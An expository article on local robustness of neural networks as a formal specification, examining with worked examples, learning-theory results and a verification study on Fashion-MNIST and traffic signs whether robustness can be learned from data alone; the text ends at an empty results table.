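# Local robustness of neural networks as a formal specification, and whether it can be learned from data

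## What it means for a network to be robust around an input

A neural network is locally robust at an input if it gives nearly the same output for every input close to that one. An image classifier should give the same answer for a photograph and for any copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice, but many do not. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a picture of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. They also show a second picture, with no pixel changed by more than 0.0078, that the same classifier labels a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If 1 stands for full brightness, 0.0078 is about two steps out of the 255 in an ordinary image file.

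The definition of local robustness fits in one line of mathematics, which is rare for anything people want from a neural network, and this attracted researchers who prove software correct. Some of them have since used it to argue more generally that networks cannot learn certain properties from data alone.

### Networks, examples and specifications

A network is a function f that takes a list of k numbers, such as the brightness of k pixels, and returns another list. It computes in layers of nodes. Each node forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a simple function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. They determine the output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever try. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues,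 2017) gives a small example with one input, two hidden nodes and one output. It computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x for every x.

The weights come from training. A training set consists of n pairs, each an input xᵢ with its desired output yᵢ, and the training program adjusts the weights w to make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here ℓ measures how far the network's output on xᵢ is from yᵢ. People often add a penalty that favours simple weights. The sum covers only the n examples, but people who deploy a network expect it to behave well on other inputs too.

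A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and it is either true or false of the program. For example, the specification "the output equals the input" is true of the tiny network above, and a line of algebra proves it for infinitely many inputs at once. For most tasks that networks perform, nobody has such a statement. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) repeats the view that a formal specification is very hard, if not impossible, to write for a task that mimics human perception. For example, no one knows a formula that separates images containing a pedestrian from all other images.

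### The formula

Robustness is easier to write down. In the version of Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a network f is robust around an input x̂ if

for all x: if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The input x̂ is fixed, while x ranges over every possible input to the network. The double bars stand for a distance. The small number ε limits how far x may be from x̂, and δ limits how far the output may then move. The inputs within distance ε of x̂ form the ε-ball around it. An x outside the ball satisfies the statement automatically because the "if" part is false.

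The statement must hold for all x in the ball, so a single x whose output moves by more than δ makes it false. Such an x is called a counterexample or, when the network is a classifier, an adversarial example. Testing a million points without finding one does not prove the statement, because the ball contains infinitely many points. A verifier is a program that reads the network's weights and searches for either a proof or a counterexample.

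Two distances are commonly used. Take a three-pixel image, x̂ = (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), and an altered copy, x = (0.53, 0.16, 0.90). The pixels differ by 0.03, 0.04 and 0. The maximum-norm distance is the largest difference, 0.04. The Euclidean distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the maximum-norm ball is a cube with sides of 0.08 centred on x̂, and the Euclidean ball is the sphere that just fits into that cube. The copy is therefore in the maximum-norm ball but outside the Euclidean ball.

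Whether the property holds for a given ε can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose the network is a single weighted sum, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and δ = 0.10. Then f(x̂) = 2.10, and the altered copy gets 2.12, which is within δ. But the corner of the cube at (0.54, 0.24, 0.94) gets 2.26, a change of 0.16, so f is not robust around x̂ in the maximum norm. It is robust in the Euclidean distance, because within a ball of radius 0.04 the output can change by at most 0.04 × √(2² + 1² + 1²), or about 0.098. The difference between the two balls grows with the number of pixels k. A corner of the cube lies at Euclidean distance ε√k from the centre, which is 28ε for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

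### Labels, and local against global robustness

A classifier returns one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. For classifiers, researchers usually drop δ and require the same label throughout the ball. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses the maximum norm and defines robustness this way: for all x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) and f(x̂) have their highest score at the same label. The version with δ also guarantees the same label when the top score at x̂ leads the runner-up by more than 2δ, since no score moves by more than δ.

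The same-label version becomes too strict close to the border between two labels. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that robustness within even a tiny ε may be acceptable there, and they prefer to bound how far each score can move, which is nearly the formula above. They tried this on one network from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, using five arbitrary inputs and ε = 0.018 for each. At three inputs, they proved that no score moved by as much as 0.01. At another, the bound of 0.01 failed but 0.02 held, and at the remaining one, only 0.03 held. So a network can be called locally robust only at a specified input and for specified bounds.

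Robustness also makes little sense as a goal by itself, because a network that always returns the same output is useless yet satisfies both versions at every input.

The property is local because x̂ stays fixed. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of global robustness in which any two inputs in a whole region that lie within ε of each other must get outputs within δ of each other. Proving this means reasoning about two runs of the network at once, over a much larger set of inputs. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. The gap has since narrowed. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports scaling verification of one form of the global property from 15 ReLU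 nodes to 500.

No classifier that uses more than one label can be globally robust in the sense that nearby inputs always get the same label, because any straight line between two inputs with different labels contains points arbitrarily close together that are labelled differently. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by adding an extra label that means "cannot certify". Fukuda and colleagues say that most verification work still aims at the local property. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), people commonly estimate global robustness by checking the balls around a set of sample inputs. The local formula also has stronger and weaker variants, and *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) compares four.

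### Accurate networks that fail

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that accurate networks lack local robustness. Much of their evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After training a network in the ordinary way, they kept its weights fixed and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to each image that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The search is approximate because the exact problem is hard, but for every network and sample they studied, it found an adversarial example that a person could hardly tell from the original.

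One network, with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, misclassified none of the training digits and 1.64% of the test digits. Changes tailored to fool it, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square over the image), made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors on the same images.

Training on a different sample of the same kind evidently does not remove a network's weakness to tailored changes. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They tailored changes in the test digits to a network from one half, scaled the changes to size 0.1, and tested the altered digits on a network of the same design from the other half. The second network misclassified 43% of them, against 2.7% under random noise of the same size. To explain this, they tentatively proposed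 that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near virtually every test image, but they said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

Within a few years, researchers had turned the finding into a requirement. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) stated it with an explicit "for every x", measuring distance in the maximum norm. This gave formal verification researchers a specification, which they need before they can verify anything, and Katz and colleagues observed that it is desirable for every network, whatever its task. Seshia and colleagues listed local and global robustness in a catalogue of formal specifications, alongside properties such as fairness. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues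 (2019) then recast the search for adversarial examples as a verification problem, with the network as the system, the attacker as its environment and robustness as the specification.

### The claim about learning

Cordeiro and ten co-authors, several of whom build verifiers, argue that robustness is a desirable property that "neural networks cannot learn from data alone", because the formula quantifies over vectors x that do not belong to the data set. Three months later, one of them, Komendantskaya (2025), repeated the claim and the reason in the same words in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, and concluded that programs containing neural networks need to carry proofs.

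As it stands, this reason rules out too much. Ordinary accuracy also concerns inputs outside the data set, which is why it is measured on a test set, and we can learn a good deal about such inputs from a finite sample. The 1.64% figure above came from 10,000 digits that were not used in training. If further digits come from the same source, the standard error of that figure is about 0.13 percentage points.

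Learning theory makes this precise. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from D, the distribution that produces the examples. A class of classifiers is learnable if, for every target error rate α and failure probability β, there is a number n of examples that is enough, for every D, for a learning rule to come within α of the best error in the class with probability at least 1 − β. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) restates the classical result that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension v is finite, where v is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Many useful classes have finite VC dimension, so if robustness is different, the reason cannot be just that its definition involves unseen inputs.

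### Average case and worst case

The word "all" is a better candidate. Local robustness at x̂ requires the right answer at all points in the ball around x̂, while error is an average over D, which rare failures barely change. If wrong answers fill one millionth of the ball, the network is not locally robust at x̂, but a thousand random probes of the ball would miss them all with probability 99.9%, and even a million would miss them all with probability 37%.

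Researchers study the softer requirement in its own right. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes whether the ball contains any adversarial example from what proportion of it is adversarial, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a training method for robustness to most perturbations rather than all. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), work from 2021 found that adding random perturbations during training reduces the adversarial proportion but leaves worst-case robustness near zero.

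Still, someone who trains a classifier wants more than good behaviour around one chosen x̂. The natural goal is that fresh inputs should usually have clean balls, and the quantity for this is the robust error:

the probability, over a fresh input x with correct label y, that at least one z in the ε-ball around x gets a label other than y.

Robust error is the fraction of inputs for which the network fails to classify every point in the surrounding ball correctly. When ε = 0, the ball contains only x, and robust error equals ordinary error. Increasing ε can never lower robust error and can raise it a lot. One network from the split MNIST experiment had an ordinary error of 2% on the test set, but Szegedy and colleagues found, for every test digit, a tailored change that made the network misclassify it. Its robust error on the test set is therefore 100% at any radius large enough to include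 all those changes.

The outer part is an average, so we can estimate it from a finite sample. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues proposed doing this for a similar quantity, the "adversarial frequency", by calculating the share of sample inputs whose balls fail. Their measure compares labels inside the ball with the network's own label at x instead of the correct one. Deciding whether a given ball fails may take a lot of computation, but the weights are known, so it needs no further data. The "for all" in the formula therefore doesn't prevent us from measuring robustness on unseen inputs, though this doesn't establish that a learner can make the robust error small.

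### Three readings of "cannot learn from data alone"

The claim of Cordeiro and colleagues can bear at least three meanings, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

(a) On this reading, no finite data set logically entails robustness. The examples fix the desired outputs at n inputs and leave the function free everywhere else, so a robust network and a fragile one might both fit them perfectly. Constructing two such networks would prove the point. The remark about quantification supports this reading most directly. But no finite data set entails accuracy either, so this reading does not make robustness a special case.

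(b) No learner that receives only examples can produce a network with the property. This is a claim in learning theory, and the word "cannot" suggests this reading. It needs a standard of success. Satisfying the formula is not enough, because a learner that ignores its data and returns a constant function satisfies it everywhere. Low robust error, with probability at least 1 − β, is a fairer standard because it also requires correct labels. The reading also depends on what "only examples" excludes. A list of labelled images contains neither ε nor a distance, and a learner that knows both is better placed than one that must guess them.

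(c) Ordinary training does not reach the property in practice. This is an empirical claim about the methods people use, and the experiments of 2013 are strong evidence for it. Some theory supports it too. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that a network that minimises training error will favour simple features that are easy to fit over the more complex robust ones, so it can generalise well in accuracy and badly in robustness. On this reading, other methods could still succeed on the same examples. The best known is adversarial training, which trains on the worst perturbed version of each example that an attack finds within the ball. Cordeiro and colleagues count it among the partial solutions. It needs no new labelled images, but a person must choose the ball, so it is debatable whether this is still learning from data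 alone.

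## Two small networks that fit the same data, one robust and one not

We can check reading (a), that no finite data set logically entails robustness, by hand with two training examples. Let the training data be the input-output pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The property is local robustness around x̂ = 0 with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, which means that every x between −0.1 and 0.1 must get an output within 0.2 of f(0).

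### Networks A and B

Both networks are weighted sums of ReLUs. The graph of ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is flat up to a kink at 0, then rises with slope 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes ReLU as off or on depending on its input. Subtracting a constant from the input moves the kink, so ReLU(x − 0.02) turns on at x = 0.02. The graph of a weighted sum of ReLUs is therefore a chain of straight pieces whose slope changes only at the kinks.

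Network A has two ReLUs:

A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Network A outputs 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. It fits the data exactly, since A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Inside the ball around x = 0, its output ranges from 0 to 0.1. A is robust there because its output never differs from A(0) by more than 0.1.

Network B adds three more:

B(x) = A(x) + 20·[ReLU(x − 0.02) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.05) + ReLU(x − 0.08)]

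The added term is 0 up to x = 0.02, where the first ReLU turns on and the term climbs with slope 20, reaching 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 at x = 0.05. There the second ReLU changes the slope to −20, and the term returns to 0 at x = 0.08. The third ReLU then turns on, the slopes cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), and the term stays at 0 for every larger x. This triangular pulse is zero at both training inputs, so B fits the data as exactly as A does. But B(0.05) = 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, more than three times what δ allows.

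The training loss is 0 for both networks, so nothing computed from the two examples alone can tell them apart.

### A pulse for any data set

Adding more data does not help. With 1,000 more examples spaced evenly across the ball, each labelled with A's output, neighbouring examples are about 0.0002 apart. A pulse of height 0.6 and half-width just under 0.0001 still fits between two of them, with a slope of about 6,000 instead of 20.

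The same trick works with k input dimensions. Take any network f that fits the data, and any point z in the ball that is neither x̂ nor a training input. Such a point always exists, because the ball is infinite and the data set is finite. Let r be the smallest distance from z to x̂ or to a training input, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Now add to f the term

h · ReLU(1 − (|x₁ − z₁| + … + |x_k − z_k|) / r).

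Since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u), this term is a small ReLU network. It is zero at x̂ and at every training input, and it equals h at z. If f(z) is within δ of f(x̂), adding the term with h = 3δ moves the output at z at least 2δ away from f(x̂). Otherwise, f already violates the robustness property. So whenever a network fits a finite data set, some network fits it equally well and is not robust at x̂.

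Data can rule robustness out, though. If (0.05, 0.65) were a third training example, every network that fitted the data would break the property.

A narrow enough pulse changes the average error on fresh inputs arbitrarily little, but local robustness at x̂ fails no matter how narrow the pulse is.

### The weights settle what the data cannot

Anyone who can read the weights of A and B can decide the "for all" in a few lines. On a straight piece, a function takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. The ends are the kinks and the two endpoints of the ball, and the weights give the position of every kink. For A and B, six evaluations are enough:

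| x | −0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| B(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The first row proves that A is robust at all of the infinitely many points in the ball, and the second contains a counterexample to B's robustness. The width of the pulse doesn't change the amount of work needed to check the network, because a pulse a million times narrower still has three kinks.

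This gets much harder with many inputs and layers. Each ReLU can be on or off, so m ReLUs allow up to 2^m combinations, each with its own linear formula. Practical verifiers avoid listing them all by bounding the outputs over whole regions and splitting a region only when its bounds are too loose.

### What random testing can miss

Random testing needs no access to the weights. It works well on B, whose output exceeds 0.2 between x = 0.0286 and x = 0.0737, which is 22.6% of the ball. The probability that ten uniform samples all miss this interval is 8%.

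In general, if a fraction p of the ball violates the property, N independent uniform samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

For p equal to one in a million and N = 10,000, that is 99%. Shrinking the pulse's half-width from 0.03 to about 0.00000013, while keeping its height at 0.6 and its centre at 0.05, gives a pulse of this kind with a slope of about 4.5 million.

A clean test still puts an upper bound on p. The probability that N samples all miss is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/N, so a clean test of N samples gives 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. For 10,000 samples the bound is 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean samples, and no number of samples brings it to zero.

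A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so in principle one could test every input in the ball, but for images there are far too many. If each of 784 pixels can take just five values, the ball contains about 10^548 images. Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, distinguish the two methods in the same way. Sampling works on very large networks but has difficulty telling a fully robust region from a nearly robust one. Symbolic analysis of the weights can tell them apart but is difficult to scale. They also point out that a yes-or-no answer leaves out a lot of information. B and its very narrow variant both fail the property, B on 22.6% of the ball and the variant on a millionth of it, and for many purposes that difference matters more than the fact that both fail.

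### Which fitting network does training reach?

The existence of B would hardly matter if training reliably ended near A. Nobody trains a network by picking at random among those that fit the data, or by adding pulses by hand. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers call its tendency to end at some fitting networks and not others the implicit bias of training.

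In one dimension the bias does work against pulses, and the reason has to do with step size. Near a minimum the loss looks like (λ/2)θ², where θ is the distance of a weight from its best value and λ is the curvature. A step of size η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last, and gradient descent cannot settle there. Sharp kinks in the network's output make the loss sharply curved. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turned this into a limit on the functions that gradient descent can settle on, extending an earlier theorem for exact fits. For a network with one hidden layer, one input, squared loss and an exact fit, the limit is

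∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The integral adds up the changes of slope at the kinks, each multiplied by a weight g(x) that depends on where the training inputs lie. For the inputs 0 and 1, g(x) = x/4 near 0. The pulse in B changes the slope by 20, 40 and 20 at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so it contributes (20 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.08)/4 = 1.0. Step sizes above 2/3 therefore exclude it. (The theorem requires that no kink lies exactly on a training input. A and B each have two such kinks, but moving them slightly outward and subtracting a constant keeps the fit and the pulse.)

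A step size of 2/3 is large. At a step size of 0.05, the limit is 19.5 and B is well within it, although this does not mean that training would arrive at B. But the one-in-a-million pulse contributes 225,000, so gradient descent cannot settle on it unless the step size is below about 0.0000044. In this case, the pulses that random testing is most likely to miss are the ones that gradient descent is least able to settle on.

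The protection has a gap at the edge of the data. Half of the ball around 0 lies to the left of 0, where there are no training inputs and g is zero. A pulse mirrored to x = −0.05 therefore contributes nothing, and no step size excludes it. Qiao and colleagues restrict their guarantees about unseen inputs to the interior of the data for the same reason.

Other results for networks with a single input also point towards smooth fits. In *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2019), Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte keep a random first layer fixed and train only the last one. As the number of hidden nodes grows, the trained network approaches a smooth spline, a curve that passes through the data with as little bending as possible. According to *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019), however, gradient descent can either behave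 like cubic spline interpolation or gather the network's kinks at particular sample points, depending on how the network is parameterised and initialised.

The closest match to network A is in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026). Its network is the difference of two ReLUs, with four trainable weights, and must give a negative output for input −1 and a positive output for input 1. The most robust solution changes sign at 0, at distance 1 from both examples. The paper proves that gradient descent approaches this solution once it classifies both examples correctly with a small enough loss. But for almost all starting weights, the distance from the boundary to the nearer example falls short of 1 by an amount that shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps. Of 10,000 trial runs, 2,368 reached a small loss. In about a tenth of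 such runs, the weights, which grow logarithmically, would need an astronomical number of steps to become large enough to bring the boundary within 0.01 of 0.

They conclude that the eventual convergence gives a false sense of security. That seems too pessimistic for this tiny problem. At the growth rate they derive, the boundary in one of those bad runs would be a little under 0.1 from the middle after a million steps, which leaves more than 90% of the best possible distance. Training is slow to reach the optimum here, but it does not end with a network like B.

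### Many dimensions

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the step-size analysis to k inputs and finds that the protection from large steps weakens quickly as k grows. In high dimensions it is easy to find a direction in which a ReLU is on for only a few training inputs. Such a ReLU can have very large weights and still add little to the curvature of the loss, much like the pulse at the edge of the data in one dimension. The paper proves that the worst-case average error over these stable solutions cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(k+1)), up to a constant, where n is the number of training examples. Halving that quantity takes 32 times as many examples at k = 9 and about 10^15 times as many at k = 99. In one experiment, large-step training produced these rarely active ReLUs and a mean squared error of 1.105,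 against 0.055 with an explicit penalty on large weights. These results concern average error, but a counterexample also requires a large, rarely active ReLU.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, addressed robustness directly. They study classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLUs and labels y = ±1, where the sign of the output is the answer. For the usual classification losses, larger outputs of the right sign always mean a smaller loss, so the weights keep growing and only their direction converges. Earlier work had described that direction for gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is small enough, the direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

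make the sum of the squared weights as small as possible, subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A single weighted sum without a constant is robust when its weights are small, because small weights mean a large distance between the examples and the boundary. Vardi and colleagues show with a counterexample that this does not hold for two layers. With k = 784 inputs, the counterexample has 784 training examples, where example j has the value 28 (√784) in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. Half have label +1 and half have label −1. Both networks below have one ReLU per example, whose output is added if the example's label is +1 and subtracted if it is −1.

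In the robust network, the ReLU for example j has the weights 2xⱼ/k and the constant −1. Its input is 2 − 1 = 1 on its own example and −1 on all others, so exactly one ReLU is on at each example. Any change to an example that flips its label has a Euclidean length of at least √k/2 = 14.

The other network halves the weights and drops the constant. Each ReLU still gives 1 on its own example, so the fit is the same, but its input on every other example is exactly 0, at the kink. Moving a positive example towards all 392 negative ones, by a total distance of 2√2 (about 2.83), turns on each negative ReLU by only 4/784, but together they contribute −2, and the output falls from 1 to −1. The label flips halfway, at a distance of about 1.41, where the output passes 0. The minimisation above favours this network because its weights are smaller, but it withstands at most about a tenth of the change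 that the robust one does. The ratio worsens as k grows, because 1.41 stays the same while √k/2 increases.

The general theorem assumes training inputs of length √k that are nearly orthogonal, a fixed share of each label, and not too many examples for the dimension. Under these conditions, a network exists that withstands any change up to a fixed fraction of √k on every training example. But every network that gradient flow can converge to, whatever its width, has counterexamples much closer to the training examples. If the number of examples n grows in proportion to k and their inner products stay bounded, the distance to these counterexamples also stays bounded. The same direction, up to sign, produces counterexamples for all the training examples in all such networks, which fits the transfer between separately trained networks that Szegedy and colleagues had observed.

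Their experiments went beyond the theorem's limit on n, with up to k^1.5 randomly labelled examples and k up to 1,000. A single small change still flipped the label of every example on the margin, and those made up at least 92% of the data. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 nodes made almost no difference.

The theorem concerns robustness only at the training inputs, and it assumes random labels, so there is no pattern to generalise. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a result without either limitation for data in well-separated clusters, each with one label. If there are enough examples to cover the clusters and gradient flow reaches a small training loss, it converges to a network that is accurate on fresh inputs. But with high probability, a change much smaller than √k flips that network's answer on a fresh input, even though another network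 of the same kind withstands changes of order √k.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent from small initial weights on clusters whose centres are at right angles. It shows that each hidden node ends up with weights close to an average of many cluster centres instead of matching one. With m clusters, the trained network fails at a radius of order √(k/m), although robustness up to order √k is achievable. The paper also proves that the same kind of network reaches the best possible order of robustness when the labels name the individual cluster and not just the class. In experiments on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, finer labels also improved robustness. A training set with these finer labels still contains no perturbed inputs and no ε.

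### An activation function that favours robustness

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a different repair that keeps the labels unchanged and replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version. For inputs of length about 1, this version multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the node's weights. With p = 3, an input at 60 degrees produces a quarter of the ordinary ReLU output, so a node that averages many cluster centres responds weakly to each of them.

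A year later, *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) proved that this works. In its setting, the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles, so any two are √2 apart. If inputs can be changed by half that distance, about 0.707, every classifier fails on at least as large a share of them as the smaller class makes up. If p is above 2, the clusters are tight enough and the initial weights are small, gradient flow on ordinary labelled examples, with no adversarial ones, converges to a classifier that withstands changes of nearly that size with high probability. With ordinary ReLUs, the trained network fails under changes of order 1/√m.

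This result contradicts any version of reading (b) that applies to all learners and all data, since plain examples were enough to produce a nearly optimal robust classifier. It covers a narrow case, with squared loss and equally many examples per cluster. Min and Vidal also used knowledge of the problem by choosing an activation function to suit clustered data. In their experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, only the network with p = 3 came close to optimal robustness. A ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the older tanh activation and a linear classifier did not reach comparable robustness.

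## Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs: training on data compared with training for the property

A test of reading (c), that ordinary training does not make networks robust in practice, needs real images, several training methods applied to the same network, and a verifier that checks whole balls. Casadio, Komendantskaya and five colleagues combined these in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, presented at a verification conference in 2022. Komendantskaya and Daggitt, one of the five, later co-wrote the paper claiming that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. The 2022 study is small and fairly old, and several of the same people improved on it in 2025 and 2026.

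### Four properties that people call robustness

Casadio and colleagues define four properties of a network f around an image x̂ with correct label y. Each begins "for all x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then", and they differ in what follows.

| Property | What must hold for every x in the ε-ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the highest score in f(x) is at the correct label y |
| Strong classification robustness | the score for y in f(x) is above a threshold τ |
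| Standard robustness | ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x̂ − x‖ |

Standard robustness is Cordeiro and colleagues' formula. Classification robustness is similar to the same-label version, but it requires the correct label, so a network that mislabels x̂ itself already fails.

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. Every x in the ball satisfies ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, so

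‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ Lε.

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. If we lower network B's pulse from 0.6 to 0.1, its output at x = 0.05 is 0.15. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this network has standard robustness around 0. Lipschitz robustness with L = 2 also allows a change of 0.2 at the edge of the ball, but only 0.1 at x = 0.05, so the network violates it.

The other implication needs an assumption about the outputs. Suppose the network ends in a softmax, which converts scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the correct label gets more than 0.5, the other labels together get less than 0.5, so none of them can have the highest score. Strong classification robustness with τ of at least 0.5 therefore implies classification robustness. A lower threshold is not enough, because with τ = 0.4, a correct label with 0.42 passes even if a wrong label gets 0.45. Casadio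 and colleagues used τ = 0.52.

Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Suppose a network gives the correct label 7 a probability of 51%, and let δ be 0.05. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, the label stays the same but standard robustness fails. If the change lowers it to 49% and another digit becomes the most probable, the label changes even though standard robustness can still hold.

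### What each training method adds to the data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images and gives each copy the label of its original. Casadio and colleagues added two copies per image, each within ε = 0.1 of it. An engineer chooses ε, how to measure distance, and how to pick the copies. The engineer is also responsible for the labels being correct, since nobody looks at the copies.

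Adversarial training changes the objective itself. In place of the loss on x̂, the training program minimises the largest loss in the ball:

max ℓ(w, (x, y)) over all x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network at every training step, so an attack estimates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x = x̂ + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w, (x̂, y))).

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, so the result is a corner of the ε-ball around x̂, which is a cube. That corner is the worst point in the ball if the network is a single weighted sum, but a network with kinks can have a worse point elsewhere in the ball.

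Network B shows how the single step can fail. Suppose we use FGSM to increase the distance between B(x) and B(0), starting just to the right of 0, where the slope is 1. FGSM jumps over the pulse to the end of the ball at x = 0.1, where the output is 0.1, so the attack finds nothing.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a pixel leaves the allowed range, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed value, which is the projection. With steps of 0.01, the third step on network B reaches x = 0.03, where the output is 0.23 and the property fails. PGD still finds the counterexample only if it starts between 0 and 0.08, which is 40% of the ball. To the left of 0 the slope is zero, so the attack never moves, and from starts above 0.08 it moves away from the pulse to 0.1.

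In adversarial training, the engineer again supplies ε, the distance and the assumption about labels. The altered images depend on the network's current weights, so the training program has to produce new ones as the weights change.

The remaining method starts from the formula and uses a differentiable logic, a set of rules for turning a logical statement into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. Casadio and colleagues used the rules of DL2, a system from 2019 in which 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 translates "a ≤ b" into max(a − b, 0), "and" into a sum and "or" into a product. The sum is zero only if every penalty is zero, and the product is zero if at least one penalty is. To handle "for all", the training program uses PGD to search the ball for the x with the largest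 penalty.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write out the result for standard robustness:

penalty = max(0, ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ − δ).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the largest penalty in the ball around 0 is 0 for network A. For network B, it is 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, at x = 0.05. Both networks have an ordinary loss of 0 on the two training examples. Casadio and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary loss a weight of 1, which would make the total loss 0 for A and 0.09 for B.

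Gradient descent can also use the penalty to determine what to change. If we replace the factor of 20 in front of B's pulse with a variable c, the output at x = 0.05 is 0.05 + 0.03c and the penalty is 0.03c − 0.15, so lowering c reduces the penalty. When c reaches 5, the output is exactly 0.2 and the penalty is 0, so training can stop with the pulse still present but low enough to pass.

For this method, the engineer supplies the formula, ε, the distance, the weight of the penalty, and δ, L or τ.

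### What the verifier could prove

Fashion-MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing and shoes, each 28 pixels square, in ten classes. The traffic signs came from a German collection, which was reduced to ten classes and converted to greyscale images 48 pixels square. Casadio and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and attacked them with PGD. For the proofs they used Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, and reduced the hidden layer to 30 nodes to make verification feasible. They checked 200 test images from each collection, with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

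| Trained for | Fashion: classification | Fashion: standard | Fashion: Lipschitz | Signs: classification | Signs: standard | Signs: Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
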